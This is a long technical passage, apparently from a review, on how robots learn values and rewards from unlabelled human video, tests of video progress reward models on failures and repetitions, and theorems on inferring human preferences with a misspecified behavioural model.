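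Chang and colleagues built a test much like this. Half of the videos showed a roundabout route to a nearby goal, 49.5% showed a route to a distant goal, and 0.5% showed the direct route to the nearby one. Policy evaluation sent the robot to the distant goal, while Q-learning consistently sent it to the nearby one. Because Q-learning trains on single steps, it can also join the first half of one tour to the second half of another, but it cannot find a doorway that isn't in any of the videos.

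In the main experiment, a successful trip scored 1 if the robot took the shortest path and less if it took a longer one. The robot averaged 0.53 over 1,075 trials and found its target in 79% of them. Cloning the estimated actions from the same videos scored 0.25, and the best run of ordinary reinforcement learning, with 20 million frames of practice, scored 0.29. Much of the robot's performance came from the detector, however. A robot that learned nothing from the videos, but explored systematically and headed for whatever the detector recognised, scored 0.46. These trials ended automatically when the robot came within a metre of its target. When the robots had to decide whether they had arrived, the scores fell to 0.22 with the videos and 0.19 without, and the margins of error overlapped.

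### Stand-in actions

The inverse model requires a robot that can practise somewhere similar. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience* (Chang, Gupta and Gupta, 2022) replaces the inverse model with action labels learned from the recordings. A network predicts the next state from the current state and one of a small set of labels. The program assigns each recorded step the label that gives the best prediction, trains the network on those assignments, and repeats. Steps that start in the same state and lead to similar next states end up sharing a label, and Q-learning then treats the labels as actions.

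Their theorem shows that the invented labels lead to the correct optimal values if, in every state, each label has the same probabilities for every next state and reward as some real action, and each real action has at least one label. The best available choice is then equally good under either set of labels. Having two labels for opening the mug cupboard is harmless, but a single label covering both the mug cupboard and the plate cupboard causes errors because the learner can no longer choose between them and averages their results. If every action has the same label, Q-learning becomes policy evaluation.

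They checked this on a small grid, using 20,000 recordings of a poor route-finder. Splitting each true action into four duplicates still gave the optimal values, but replacing half of the labels at random did not. They then compared values learned with the invented labels against values learned with the true actions, by rank correlation:

| Environment | One label for everything | Invented labels | Second run with true actions |
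|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Freeway (a video game) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Navigation in a scanned building | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Simulated kitchen robot | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The play in the recorded Freeway games was already fairly purposeful, so the labels had little to correct. In the 2020 paper's branching test, path efficiency was 0.53 with policy evaluation, 0.82 with invented labels and 0.95 with the inverse model.

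The method fails when outcomes depend on chance. If the footage shows a hundred people scratching lottery cards and one of them winning, the program gives the winning step its own label. Q-learning then treats winning as an action that anyone holding a card can choose. The footage would look the same if everyone could choose to win and only one person did, and Chang and colleagues prove that any deterministic method learning from observations alone has this weakness.

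Stand-in actions are now common in robotics. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes systems that learn them from large amounts of video and then map them to a particular robot's commands. One such system, in *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), succeeds 92% of the time on RoboTwin, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. But stand-in actions supply only what the person did, not the rewards. For their 2022 method, Chang, Gupta and Gupta assume that the data already include rewards, arguing that people can often add a few reward labels with little effort.

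### Treating any state as a possible goal

Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, removed the need for reward labels in the video. Their intention-conditioned value function takes a current state s, an outcome s₊ and an intention z. It estimates how often, with later visits discounted, someone who starts in s and acts optimally for z will be in s₊:

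V(s, s₊, z) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s₊)], where 1(·) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the experiments, every intention was to reach some state that appears in the data. The training program draws one recorded step, from s to s′, and separately draws an outcome and an intention. It then estimates whether the step would have been a good one for someone with that intention:

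A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z), where r_z(s) is 1 if s is the intended state and 0 otherwise.

If A is positive, the step counts more heavily when the program updates V(s, s₊, z) towards 1(s = s₊) + γV(s′, s₊, z). When the woman making tea reaches for the wrong cupboard, the step gets a high weight if the program has sampled the plates as the intention and a low weight if it has sampled the mugs. The program doesn't have to infer which she wanted. Her detour also does less damage than in VIP, where it lengthens the learned distance to the mugs.

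In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to cross mazes from a million unlabelled frames followed by 250,000 labelled steps. On four datasets it scored between 0.32 and 0.75, compared with 0.18 to 0.45 without the unlabelled frames and 0.41 to 0.75 when all the data had labels. Ghosh and colleagues also trained on about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games, including one recording filmed off a screen with a phone. Their method beat the other pre-training methods on three of the games. Like the invented labels, their estimate of A does not distinguish luck from skill, but they found this only a minor problem in their experiments.

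Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025) applied the idea to about 3,000 hours of Ego4D video in *ViVa* (unrelated to the 2026 value model of the same name, which separates successful from failed attempts). They continued training on recordings from the robot's own surroundings, then gave the robot a penalty that grew with its estimated distance from a chosen goal. The robot learned to put an object in a tray after training on recordings of grasping attempts, fewer than half of them successful, and of unrelated work with drawers. A rival method that mixed the same recordings directly into the robot's practice failed. The Ego4D video roughly doubled performance when recordings from the robot's surroundings were scarce, but performance was poor when there were none.

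In *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of function for a real robot arm, first on Ego4D, then on robot recordings of other tasks, and finally on ten demonstrations of the target task. They report that the arm coped better with new objects and clutter than one trained with VIP. In the last stage, they rewarded only the final three steps of each demonstration. This assumes that a recording ends at its goal, but only for recordings that an operator made to show that task.

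### How aimless the recordings can be

These methods can train on any recording, but they learn better from some than from others. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) asked people to operate a simulated robot arm however they liked, at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons. The training program uses hindsight relabelling, taking random windows of about a second and treating each window's final state as the goal. The label is safe only in the sense that the final state was certainly reachable, whether or not anyone wanted it.

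There can be several ways to get from one state to another. A ball can be placed in a cup or tossed in, for example, and a policy that averages the two movements may fail at both. Lynch and colleagues therefore trained a second network to summarise each window as a "plan" and gave the plan to the policy along with the goal. A single policy trained on about seven hours of play succeeded on 85.5% of trials across 18 tasks, compared with an average of 70.3% for 18 separate policies, each cloned from 100 demonstrations of its own task. When trained on only 30 minutes of play, the single policy succeeded on 71.8% of trials.

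*DreamFormer* (2026) describes play data as collected "without predefined goals", but Lynch and colleagues say that play is "not arbitrary behavior". On their account, the operator imagines a result, chooses a way to get it and carries it out, then thinks of another. Learning from play therefore still assumes that the operator has a purpose at each moment, but not that a single purpose runs through the whole recording. *PLATO* (2022) objects that random windows treat every stretch of the log as equally important, though many matter little to the result. It instead cuts the log wherever the robot starts or stops handling an object.

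Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, tested data with less purpose than this. They recorded a four-legged robot in the same mazes under two controllers. One travelled to a series of randomly chosen places, and the other picked a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of added noise. The recordings included the robot's actions. Six methods then learned from them to reach whatever place the tester named, and the best of the six succeeded this often:

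| Maze and input | Trips to chosen places | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, exact positions | 96% | 37% |
| Large, exact positions | 91% | 10% |
| Medium, camera images | 94% | 0% |
| Large, camera images | 84% | 0% |

Randomness did less harm in another of their tests, where a robot arm had pressed buttons in arbitrary order. Each press changed the colour of that button and its neighbours. From these recordings, the best method learned to produce requested colour patterns 95% of the time on a three-by-three board and 26% of the time on a four-by-four board. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the arm made each press competently, even though the order was arbitrary, while the walking robot's movements were erratic from moment to moment. This fits the results from play, since it seems to matter that footage contains short stretches in which somebody gets something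 done, and to matter much less that those stretches follow an overall plan.

### Reading a goal from one demonstration

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) trains a simulated robot without footage. The robot sets itself goals, favouring places it has rarely visited, and practises reaching them. After training, it watches one expert demonstration, infers the expert's goal and pursues it.

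They point out that someone who flies for six hours to attend a three-hour wedding does not enjoy flights twice as much as weddings. An observer who ranked states by time spent in them would get this wrong. Their rule for the probability of a goal g, given a demonstration τ, corrects for it:

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g).

The sum is the reward the demonstration would have earned if g were the goal. Z_g is larger when many possible trajectories would earn a lot of reward for g. Someone who only wanted to be on a plane could have taken many trips with more flying, so six hours in the air is weak evidence for that goal. Z_g is hard to calculate, so a network learns to infer goals from the robot's own practice runs, where the goal is known.

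Wantlin and colleagues prove that this recovers the right distribution over goals, provided the expert pursues a goal near-optimally in the maximum-entropy sense. In every simulated environment tested, their method earned a larger share of the expert's reward than either of two competing methods. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator has a single goal and pursues it efficiently, and the other methods in this section avoid those assumptions. In one experiment, Wantlin and colleagues took the last state as the goal and warned that this can fail when a goal is reached only briefly, such as tossing a ball to a certain height. To imitate experts who were running or jumping, they had to let goals include height and speed.

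### Where the goal comes from

| Method | What it learns before the task | Who or what picks the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| House tours | How far each view is from each kind of object | Researchers, by choosing what the detector looks for |
| Invented action labels | How far each state is from reward | Whoever labelled the rewards |
| Intention-conditioned values | How to get from any state to any other | A user's goal, or rewarded robot data |
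| Play with hindsight labels | Which actions connect two states | A user's goal image |
| Contrastive goal inference | How to reach self-chosen goals | An expert, whose demonstration the method treats as goal-directed |

The mathematics of intention-conditioned values makes the division of labour explicit. For any reward function r, the total discounted reward of someone acting on intention z is

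V_r(s) = Σ r(s₊) · V(s, s₊, z), summed over all outcomes s₊.

The footage helps estimate V, and r can be anything. With perfect training and footage that covers everything, V would depend only on how the world works. Footage of two people with opposite tastes would then produce the same V if it showed the same states and steps for both.

One could try to invert the function by searching for the intention under which the woman's recorded steps look best. That would be goal inference again, and it would assume that her steps were good ones for whatever she wanted. A program could also ask a video-captioning model to name the goal, an option that McCarthy and colleagues raise for unlabeled footage. A caption such as "making tea" would be enough for many robots, but the captioning model would itself have had to infer which part of the recording showed her goal.

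Having to specify the goal is a small burden when teaching robots skills. An engineer who wants a mug on a shelf can supply a picture of one, and can now train the robot on footage of failed grasps, detours and strangers' house tours. McCarthy and colleagues still count the need for goal images as a limitation, because someone has to produce a picture of a result that may not exist yet.

These methods give an observer only part of what they need to learn the woman's values. They help because a choice is hard to interpret without knowing what else the person could have done. A function trained on footage of enough kitchens could show that the mugs were one cupboard away, and that she could have walked to the window without making tea first, so making it took extra effort. It would not explain why she opened the plate cupboard or looked at her phone.

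## Tests of video reward models on failures, detours and repeated actions

A robot that learns by practising needs a score for each attempt, and most of its early attempts go wrong. Progress reward models supply these scores by estimating how far a task has advanced, usually from video and a written instruction. Many of them learned from recordings in which nothing went wrong. During 2026, several groups tested them on pauses, repetitions, mistakes and failures.

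### One hesitation and every earlier frame

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, object to methods such as VIP that measure a frame's value by its distance from the final frame. A pause then lowers the value of every earlier frame, as it did in the tea recording. They wanted a hesitation to affect only the moment when it happens.

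Their method therefore predicts only the next movement. It collects clips of one task, such as opening a microwave, from Ego4D and a similar collection called Epic Kitchens, and follows a grid of points on the objects involved. A neural network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. When a robot attempts the task, the program compares the predicted movement of each point, Δp, with the movement it observes, Δq. The reward for that step is

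r = Σ max(cos(Δp, Δq), 0), summed over the points.

The cosine is 1 when a point moves in the predicted direction. When the point moves the opposite way, the cosine is negative and the formula counts it as 0. A pause in a demonstration can spoil the prediction for that moment but mostly doesn't affect the others. They can still change somewhat because the network also receives the fraction of the video that has elapsed, and a pause changes that fraction for both earlier and later frames.

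They compared the two rewards on a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy cloned from ten demonstrations of each task and then had 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with predicted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23% | 77% |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Wipe coffee grounds into a bin | 40% | 22% | 57% |

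Each figure in the last two columns averages three training runs of 20 trials each, and results varied widely between runs. Still, practising with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. VIP did better in simulation, where the robot had about 20 times as much practice. It matched the motion reward there at opening a cabinet, but not a microwave.

None of these experiments varied how much the people in the videos hesitated, so they don't show that hesitation caused VIP's trouble. The failures that Verghese and Atkeson describe came instead from irrelevant features in the goal image, a problem that Vélez García and colleagues measured in simulation. In one cloth-folding run, the robot skipped the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite one and stopped. The goal image showed the gripper above the folded cloth, and VIP rewarded the gripper's position. In a microwave attempt,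 the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave it some reward, while the motion reward gave none because the door had not moved.

The motion reward also has a weakness, because its formula counts movement in the opposite direction as 0. A robot that pushes the door shut again therefore loses no reward, whereas VIP subtracts reward for any step away from the goal.

### Eight presses of one button

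A robot has to press the same button eight times. The scene looks the same after each press, but the correct progress score has risen by 12.5 points out of 100. A model that sees only a single image must give the same estimate every time, and its best estimate, about 56, is wrong by 25 points on average. TimeRewarder has the same problem when a hand looks identical entering and leaving a drawer, and the proposed fix was to show the model earlier frames.

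In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models benefit from that cure. They gathered 120 recordings of 24 robot tasks in which the current image is not enough to judge progress. The model may have to remember something now out of sight, such as which mat a block came from, or know which steps are complete or how many repetitions have taken place. The researchers ran five progress models on every recording twice, first with the instruction for the whole task and then with the instruction for the current step only. For the second run, they marked by hand where each of 552 steps began and ended.

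| Model | Average error, whole-task instruction | Average error, current step and its true starting point | Average error, current step but the model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

When given the whole-task instruction, even models that read the entire history made large errors. On the button task, the estimate stayed flat while the robot kept pressing. On a task with three tubes to insert, the estimate was 78% when only one was in place.

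Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate progress but need the right context to do it. The middle column supports this less than it seems to. The recordings average 4.6 steps each, so one step covers about 22 points. If progress within a step is even, a program that knew the current step and always guessed its midpoint would be off by about 5.4 points. Four of the five models beat that guess, by two points at most, and TOPReward does worse. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the hand-marked boundaries, which put every estimate in roughly the right fifth of the scale. In the last column, each step starts from the model's own estimate for the end of the previous one, so errors carry over, and ProgressLM gains almost nothing.

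They then replaced the human annotator with general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One names the current step and describes how the scene should look when it is complete. The progress model scores the step, and a second vision-language model checks the scene against the description before the next step begins. With Robometer as the progress model, the error fell from 25.4 points to 9.3 without retraining.

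A smaller test resembles the example of the woman who makes tea and then wanders to the window. The researchers deleted steps from the instruction, so the video went on to show more than the instruction asked for, and a correct estimate would end at 100. The loop was off by 15.8 points on average and the other methods by 24 to 40, and only the loop reached 100. When the researchers cut the video short, TOPReward was off by 50 points, Robometer by 33 and the loop by 7. Every action in a shortened video is correct, so its last scene can easily be mistaken for the end of the task. These tests used only 15 altered examples in total, including a third kind whose instruction was unrelated to the video.

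### A recording played forwards and then backwards

*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that plan a batch of movements at a time. A small network monitors progress, and if the remaining movements no longer seem to advance the task, the robot discards them and plans again. The network learns from the same t/T time labels as VITA. This is useful on ordinary tasks. On the hardest of three real-robot tasks, packing hand cream, success rose from 50% to 63% over 30 trials.

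To find out where time labels fail, Ye and colleagues took demonstrations of a robot fetching drinks and added a reversed copy to the end of each. In the combined video, the robot completes the task and then appears to undo it. Every view occurs twice, and its two labels add up to 1. A view from a quarter of the way through has labels of 0.25 and 0.75. The opening scene is labeled 0 at the start and 1 at the end, even though the drinks are back where they began.

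With these labels, the best prediction for a model that sees only the image is always 0.5. The monitor also carries a memory from step to step and receives the step number as an input, so in principle it could have fit the labels perfectly by counting steps. Instead, its predictions were erratic and unrelated to the labels, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that it infers progress from the scene rather than from elapsed time. That is plausible for this monitor, but they tried one task and one small network, and they show the result as a graph without a correlation figure. VITA, by contrast, did learn to track time when its training included every stretch of each video.

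They conclude from the result that time labels are valid only if each moment of the recording looks different from every other. Stirring and wiping fail this condition, and so does opening the wrong cupboard and closing it again, because the closed cupboard looks the same as it did before.

### Mistakes followed by recovery

Reversed video is easy to make, but real mistakes look different from it. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset of 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in all, of a real robot turning parcels over to expose their labels and scanning medicine bottles. In 263 of the recordings, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object or grasping at nothing, and then recovers. Every recording ends in success. Annotators marked the stages of each task, the start and end of each mistake, and when the task began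 and finished. About a quarter of the frames come before the task begins or after it finishes, and a t/T label would count all of them as progress.

Their labels rise evenly within each stage and fall during a mistake as fast as they had been rising. For example, if the label is at 0.40 and rising by 0.01 per frame when the robot drops a bottle, a 20-frame mistake lowers it to 0.20. If the stage has 15 frames left and should end at 0.50, the label then climbs by 0.02 per frame. The fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so a bottle that rolls away in half a second lowers the label less than a long fumble that changes nothing.

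The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier frames and gives a probability for each level of progress. If an image fits two stages equally well, one at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, the average of 0.5 matches neither, so REMORA picks whichever likely value is closer to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this gave an average error of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same probability distribution. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 recordings contained mistakes, the two methods performed practically equally.

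Wang and colleagues also compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier model built around stage labels. REMORA's error was lower on parcels (1.1 points against 1.8) and on bottles (3.3 against 3.5), though SARM ordered the bottle frames slightly better (rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959). Both models were trained on labels that fall during mistakes, so the comparison does not show how much those labels help.

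### What a clock would score

Wang and colleagues had to change the usual score, value-order correlation, to measure the order of the frames. The score comes from GVL, a method that shows a general-purpose vision-language model a video's frames in shuffled order and asks how far the task has advanced in each. It measures how well these estimates agree with frame order, and has the weakness already seen in VITA's tests. A model scores lower if it correctly reduces its estimate when a robot drops a bottle, while a program that outputs t/T gets a perfect score even on failed attempts.

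Testing on recordings chosen for steady progress hides this further. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged their progress reward on 700 successful recordings, selected for steady progress, and 300 failures. They calculated agreement with frame order and steadiness of increase on the successes alone, and their method scored 0.998 and 0.992. The t/T program would have scored 1 on both. They used the failures for separate measures of how far apart the rewards for successes and failures lie. Their method did best on those too, and the t/T program could not have separated successes from failures.

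In *SRPO*, the reward also helped raise a policy's success rate from 49% to 99% on a standard set of simulated tasks. This gain shows that the reward is useful, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. They also note that a benchmark containing only successful, steady demonstrations cannot show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time.

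*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusual comparison in its results, a naive "Monotonic Baseline" that is close to a simple timer because its progress estimate only rises. The benchmark uses text instead of video. It has 2,454 records of programs and people doing tasks such as household chores in a text game or shopping on a simulated website, and it pairs expert records with failures produced by random actions. On the paper's error measure, 0 means perfect agreement with the correct progress, about 0.71 means no correlation and 1 means exact opposition.

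The baseline scored 0.540, where lower is better. VLWM-critic, a model trained elsewhere to judge progress, scored 0.738, slightly worse than unrelated numbers would score. Shen and colleagues also trained five models, each on one of the five environments, and two of them did worse than the baseline when tested on all five environments. Their own method, which lists the objects in a scene with their properties and compares them with the goal, scored 0.297.

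The baseline had an advantage because the correct answers for the expert records were themselves t/T. Shen and colleagues had added random steps at the beginning and end of those records to weaken the link between time and progress, but the baseline, whose predictions only rise, still outperformed a trained critic.

### Comparing one attempt with another

The t/T program finishes every recording with an estimate of 1, so it cannot rank a success above a failure. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built such rankings into training in *ROBOMETER*. Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts.

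Successful recordings get t/T labels. To keep those labels honest, Liang and colleagues looked at ten recordings from each source to find where the task really ended, because in some datasets operators had gone on recording after they finished. Failed recordings have no obvious label, since progress may have risen and fallen several times. Robometer therefore sees two recordings at once and learns to pick the one that better carries out the instruction. The pairs are of three kinds:

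- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances;
- a recording that matches the instruction and one made for a different instruction;
- a clip of a success and the same clip with part of it rewound, as if the robot had undone its own work.

The test used 976 new recordings from three institutions. It scored frame order in the same way as GVL. It also scored how well the model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. This ranking score was the share of pairs the model ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly.

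| Training | Frame order | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding failures hardly changes the frame-order score but roughly doubles the ranking score, from 0.31 to 0.64. If there are no ties, this means the model orders about 82% of pairs correctly, up from 66%. Someone who looked only at frame order would miss this improvement.

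Results on a second dataset, of robot errors and corrections, show the same split. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a general vision-language model on this dataset, it scored 0.73 for frame order but only 0.10 for ranking. Robometer, which was not fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 0.65 for frame order and 0.44 for ranking.

RoboReward, Robometer's main competitor, scores each recording from 1 to 5. It creates failure examples by having a language model write an instruction that the video does not carry out, so that the video counts as a poor attempt at it. On the 976 recordings, the one of its two versions that ranked attempts better scored 0.88 for frame order and 0.50 for ranking. Robometer scored 0.55 for ranking when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, so roughly a third of its lead came from the training method and the rest from the larger dataset. GVL, which is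 not trained for this task, scored 0.21 for frame order and 0.19 for ranking.

The difference also showed on a real robot arm that began with a 20% success rate. With Robometer as the reward, it reached 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the error. On a two-stage task, the arm reached 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Each result is based on 20 trials. Robometer was also off by 25 points in the ProgressCompass tests, so training on a million recordings, including failures, had not enabled it to count repeated steps.

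### The extra supervision each remedy needs

Time labels are popular because they cost nothing beyond the recordings. Every repair adds something.

| Remedy | What the model can learn from it | What someone has to supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewound clips | Progress can fall | Successful recordings only | Some reversals are physically impossible |
| Changed instructions | The right movements can serve the wrong task | Instructions, and often a language model to write new ones | The movements are still competent |
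| Comparisons with real failures | How attempts really go wrong | An outcome for every recording | They give an order, not an amount |
| Stage labels | Steps take different times on different occasions | Stage boundaries, usually for each task | Pauses inside a stage still count as progress |
| Mistake labels | When progress reverses | The start and end of every mistake | The size of each fall is an assumption |
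| Naming the current step | Which of several identical views this is | Other models running alongside | Slow, and errors in the step carry over |

Rewinding videos takes the least effort of these methods, and both SARM and an earlier model called ReWiND rely on it. It works well for a drawer, because opening one in reverse looks much like closing it. But a rewound video of someone pouring tea shows the tea rising back into the pot, which never happens, and it doesn't show real failures such as the cup overflowing. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, which is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that real failures improved the rankings beyond what artificial pairs had achieved.

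Stage labels limit how much a pause can distort the progress scale. If boiling the water always covers the first half of the scale, a woman who reads her phone while the kettle heats changes the labels only within that half. However, stage labels require everyone to make tea in recognisable stages. Naming the step as the robot works is more flexible but slower. The loop in *ProgressCompass* took 115 seconds per recording, or about 40 when it processed several at once.

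All of these labels refer to one named task. An annotator marking the tea video would label the phone a pause, or perhaps a mistake. That label is correct for making tea, but it discards evidence of what the woman cares about, as trimming the clip does.

### Finding the intended end of a failed attempt

If someone runs at a box, jumps and falls off, the last frame of the video shows a person on the floor. A method that treated that frame as the goal would teach a robot to fall. A human viewer can tell what the person was trying to do, and *Track-and-Complete* (Idrees and Choi, 2026) uses a vision-language model to guess the intended action.

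Idrees and Choi chose six clips from Oops!, a collection of videos of people's accidents, and used each one to teach a simulated humanoid robot a different task. Software converts the person's movements into movements for the robot. GPT-5 then infers the intended result from frames of the clip, writes three possible reward functions for reaching it, and estimates when the attempt started to go wrong. During training, the robot earns reward for copying the person up to about that time and for achieving the intended result throughout. They kept whichever of the three reward functions led to the most successes.

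| Task | Success with the inferred reward only | Success with the copied opening as well |
|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 0% | 99% |
| Kick a football into a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Walk along a log | 0% | 100% |
| Jump onto a box | 0% | 76% |
| Handstand | 0% | 56% |
| Backflip | 0% | 42% |

When trained only on the inferred reward, which specified the goal, the robot learned to stay on its feet but never completed a task. It learned the run-up, the crouch or the swing of the leg from the failed attempt.

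GPT-5's guesses about the goal were better than some of the rewards it wrote. For the backflip, being upside down earned only 5% of the reward, so a robot that stopped copying early would jump backwards and land without turning over. GPT-5 also mistimed the start of the failed handstand, placing it at about 2.5 seconds. The robot did best when it kept copying until about 6.7 seconds, by which time the motion had already brought it upside down on its hands.

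Idrees and Choi don't assume that a recording ends in success, but they rely more heavily on the assumption that it has a purpose. They selected clips whose intended result was possible in the simulator and whose opening was worth copying, and they wrote the tests for success by hand. The purpose of an accident video is also unusually clear, because people seldom run at a box for any other reason. The purpose is much less clear in the tea recording. When the woman opens the cupboard of plates, a model would first have to determine whether she had failed to find the mugs or succeeded in finding a plate.

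## Theorems on inferring rewards with a wrong model of behaviour

A vision-language model that watched the woman open the plate cupboard would probably guess that she was looking for mugs. The guess might be right, but it would rest on what people usually want when the kettle is on rather than on her movements. Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) show why behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants. They also set limits on how wrong an inferred reward can be when the observer's model of people is slightly inaccurate.

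### Three explanations of one habit

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

Suppose that while the kettle heats, the woman can either look at her phone or watch the kettle, and that she always looks at her phone. At least three accounts fit:

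| Explanation | Reward for the phone | Reward for the kettle | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| She always does the opposite of what she wants | 0 | 1 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Look at the phone, whatever the rewards are |

All three predict the phone every time, so filming her for another year would not favour any of them. But the right way to help her depends on which is true. A helper should hand her the phone if she is rational, should hide it if she does the opposite of what she wants, and need not do either if she wants nothing.

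Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between these accounts, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. With a few extra lines, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour in every situation becomes a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. Adding a planner that picks the highest reward gives the rational account. Reversing the rewards and having the planner pick the lowest gives the second account, and a planner that runs the program and ignores the rewards gives the third. No account can be much shorter than these, because running its planner on its reward function must also reproduce her behaviour.

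The true account is probably longer. Perhaps she would rather leave the phone alone but reaches for it out of habit, more often when she has slept badly. Describing this requires a reward function and an account of both the habit and how poor sleep affects it. A program that only reproduces her behaviour doesn't need to separate her wishes from her mistakes. An observer can choose among the explanations only by adding an assumption, for instance that people seldom do the opposite of what they want. Attempts to learn people's biases from data also need some such assumption.

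Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation. For the woman in the kitchen, the record would include what she does with the ten-second kettle. The observer still could not tell whether she wanted the message or had a habit she would rather lose. It could predict her actions perfectly, including her mistakes, in either case. To help her do better than she does alone, it would need a model of which actions were mistakes, which more data or computing power would not provide.

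### Which departures each model tolerates

IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance with a behavioural model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out what happens when that model is wrong.

Call the assumed model f and the way the woman really acts g. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If her true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward function R′ that explains it:

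f(R′) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R*. The definition adds two main conditions. First, f must recover an equivalent reward when it is correct. Second, f must be able to produce every policy that g can, so that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

Two reward functions can be called "equivalent" if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The looser definition is enough for a robot that can carry out an optimal policy, but the stricter one matters when the robot can't and has to choose between imperfect policies.

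| Assumed model | Recovers the optimal policies if | Recovers the full ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right, and she uses every equally good action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | She takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | At most β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Her behaviour meets a condition with no simple description | At most the weight on variety is wrong |

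The Boltzmann model can therefore still identify the best behaviour when people make many kinds of mistakes, as long as they choose the best action most often. Someone who opens the mug cupboard on 51 mornings and the plate cupboard on 49 still reveals which is better, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. This does not hold in the earlier example, where habit takes her to the old cupboard 60 times out of 100, because she takes the worse action more often.

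If the observer has to infer the full ranking correctly, the only error the same model can contain is a wrong β. Suppose there is a third cupboard of glasses, which she could use for tea if she had to, and that out of habit she opens the plate cupboard more often than the glass cupboard. The observer correctly infers that mugs are best, but wrongly infers that plates are better than glasses. If someone locks the mug cupboard, a robot using this reward will fetch a plate instead of a glass.

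The optimality model fares worst. It treats every action as the best available, so it can explain a mistake only as a preference. Even when the demonstrator is optimal, her behaviour shows only which actions are best, not how the others compare. The maximum-entropy model lies between the two. It includes a bonus for varied choices, so an agent that follows it may often take a worse action that keeps more options open.

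### A small error in the discount rate

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate explain why with a three-state environment, which also fits the kitchen. The woman can go straight from the kettle to making tea, or she can look at her phone first. We can take any reward function, subtract 90 from the reward for picking up the phone, and add 100 to the reward for going from the phone to the tea.

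With a discount factor of 0.9, the change to the value of the detour is

−90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0.

Someone with this discount factor would behave the same under either reward function, so an observer who assumes 0.9 has no grounds for choosing between them. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.95, the change is −90 + 95 = 5, which may be enough to make the detour the better choice. A real factor of 0.901 gives the same result if the two adjustments are fifty times as large. However close the assumed factor is to the real one, there are two reward functions that the observer can't tell apart but that would lead the person to behave differently.

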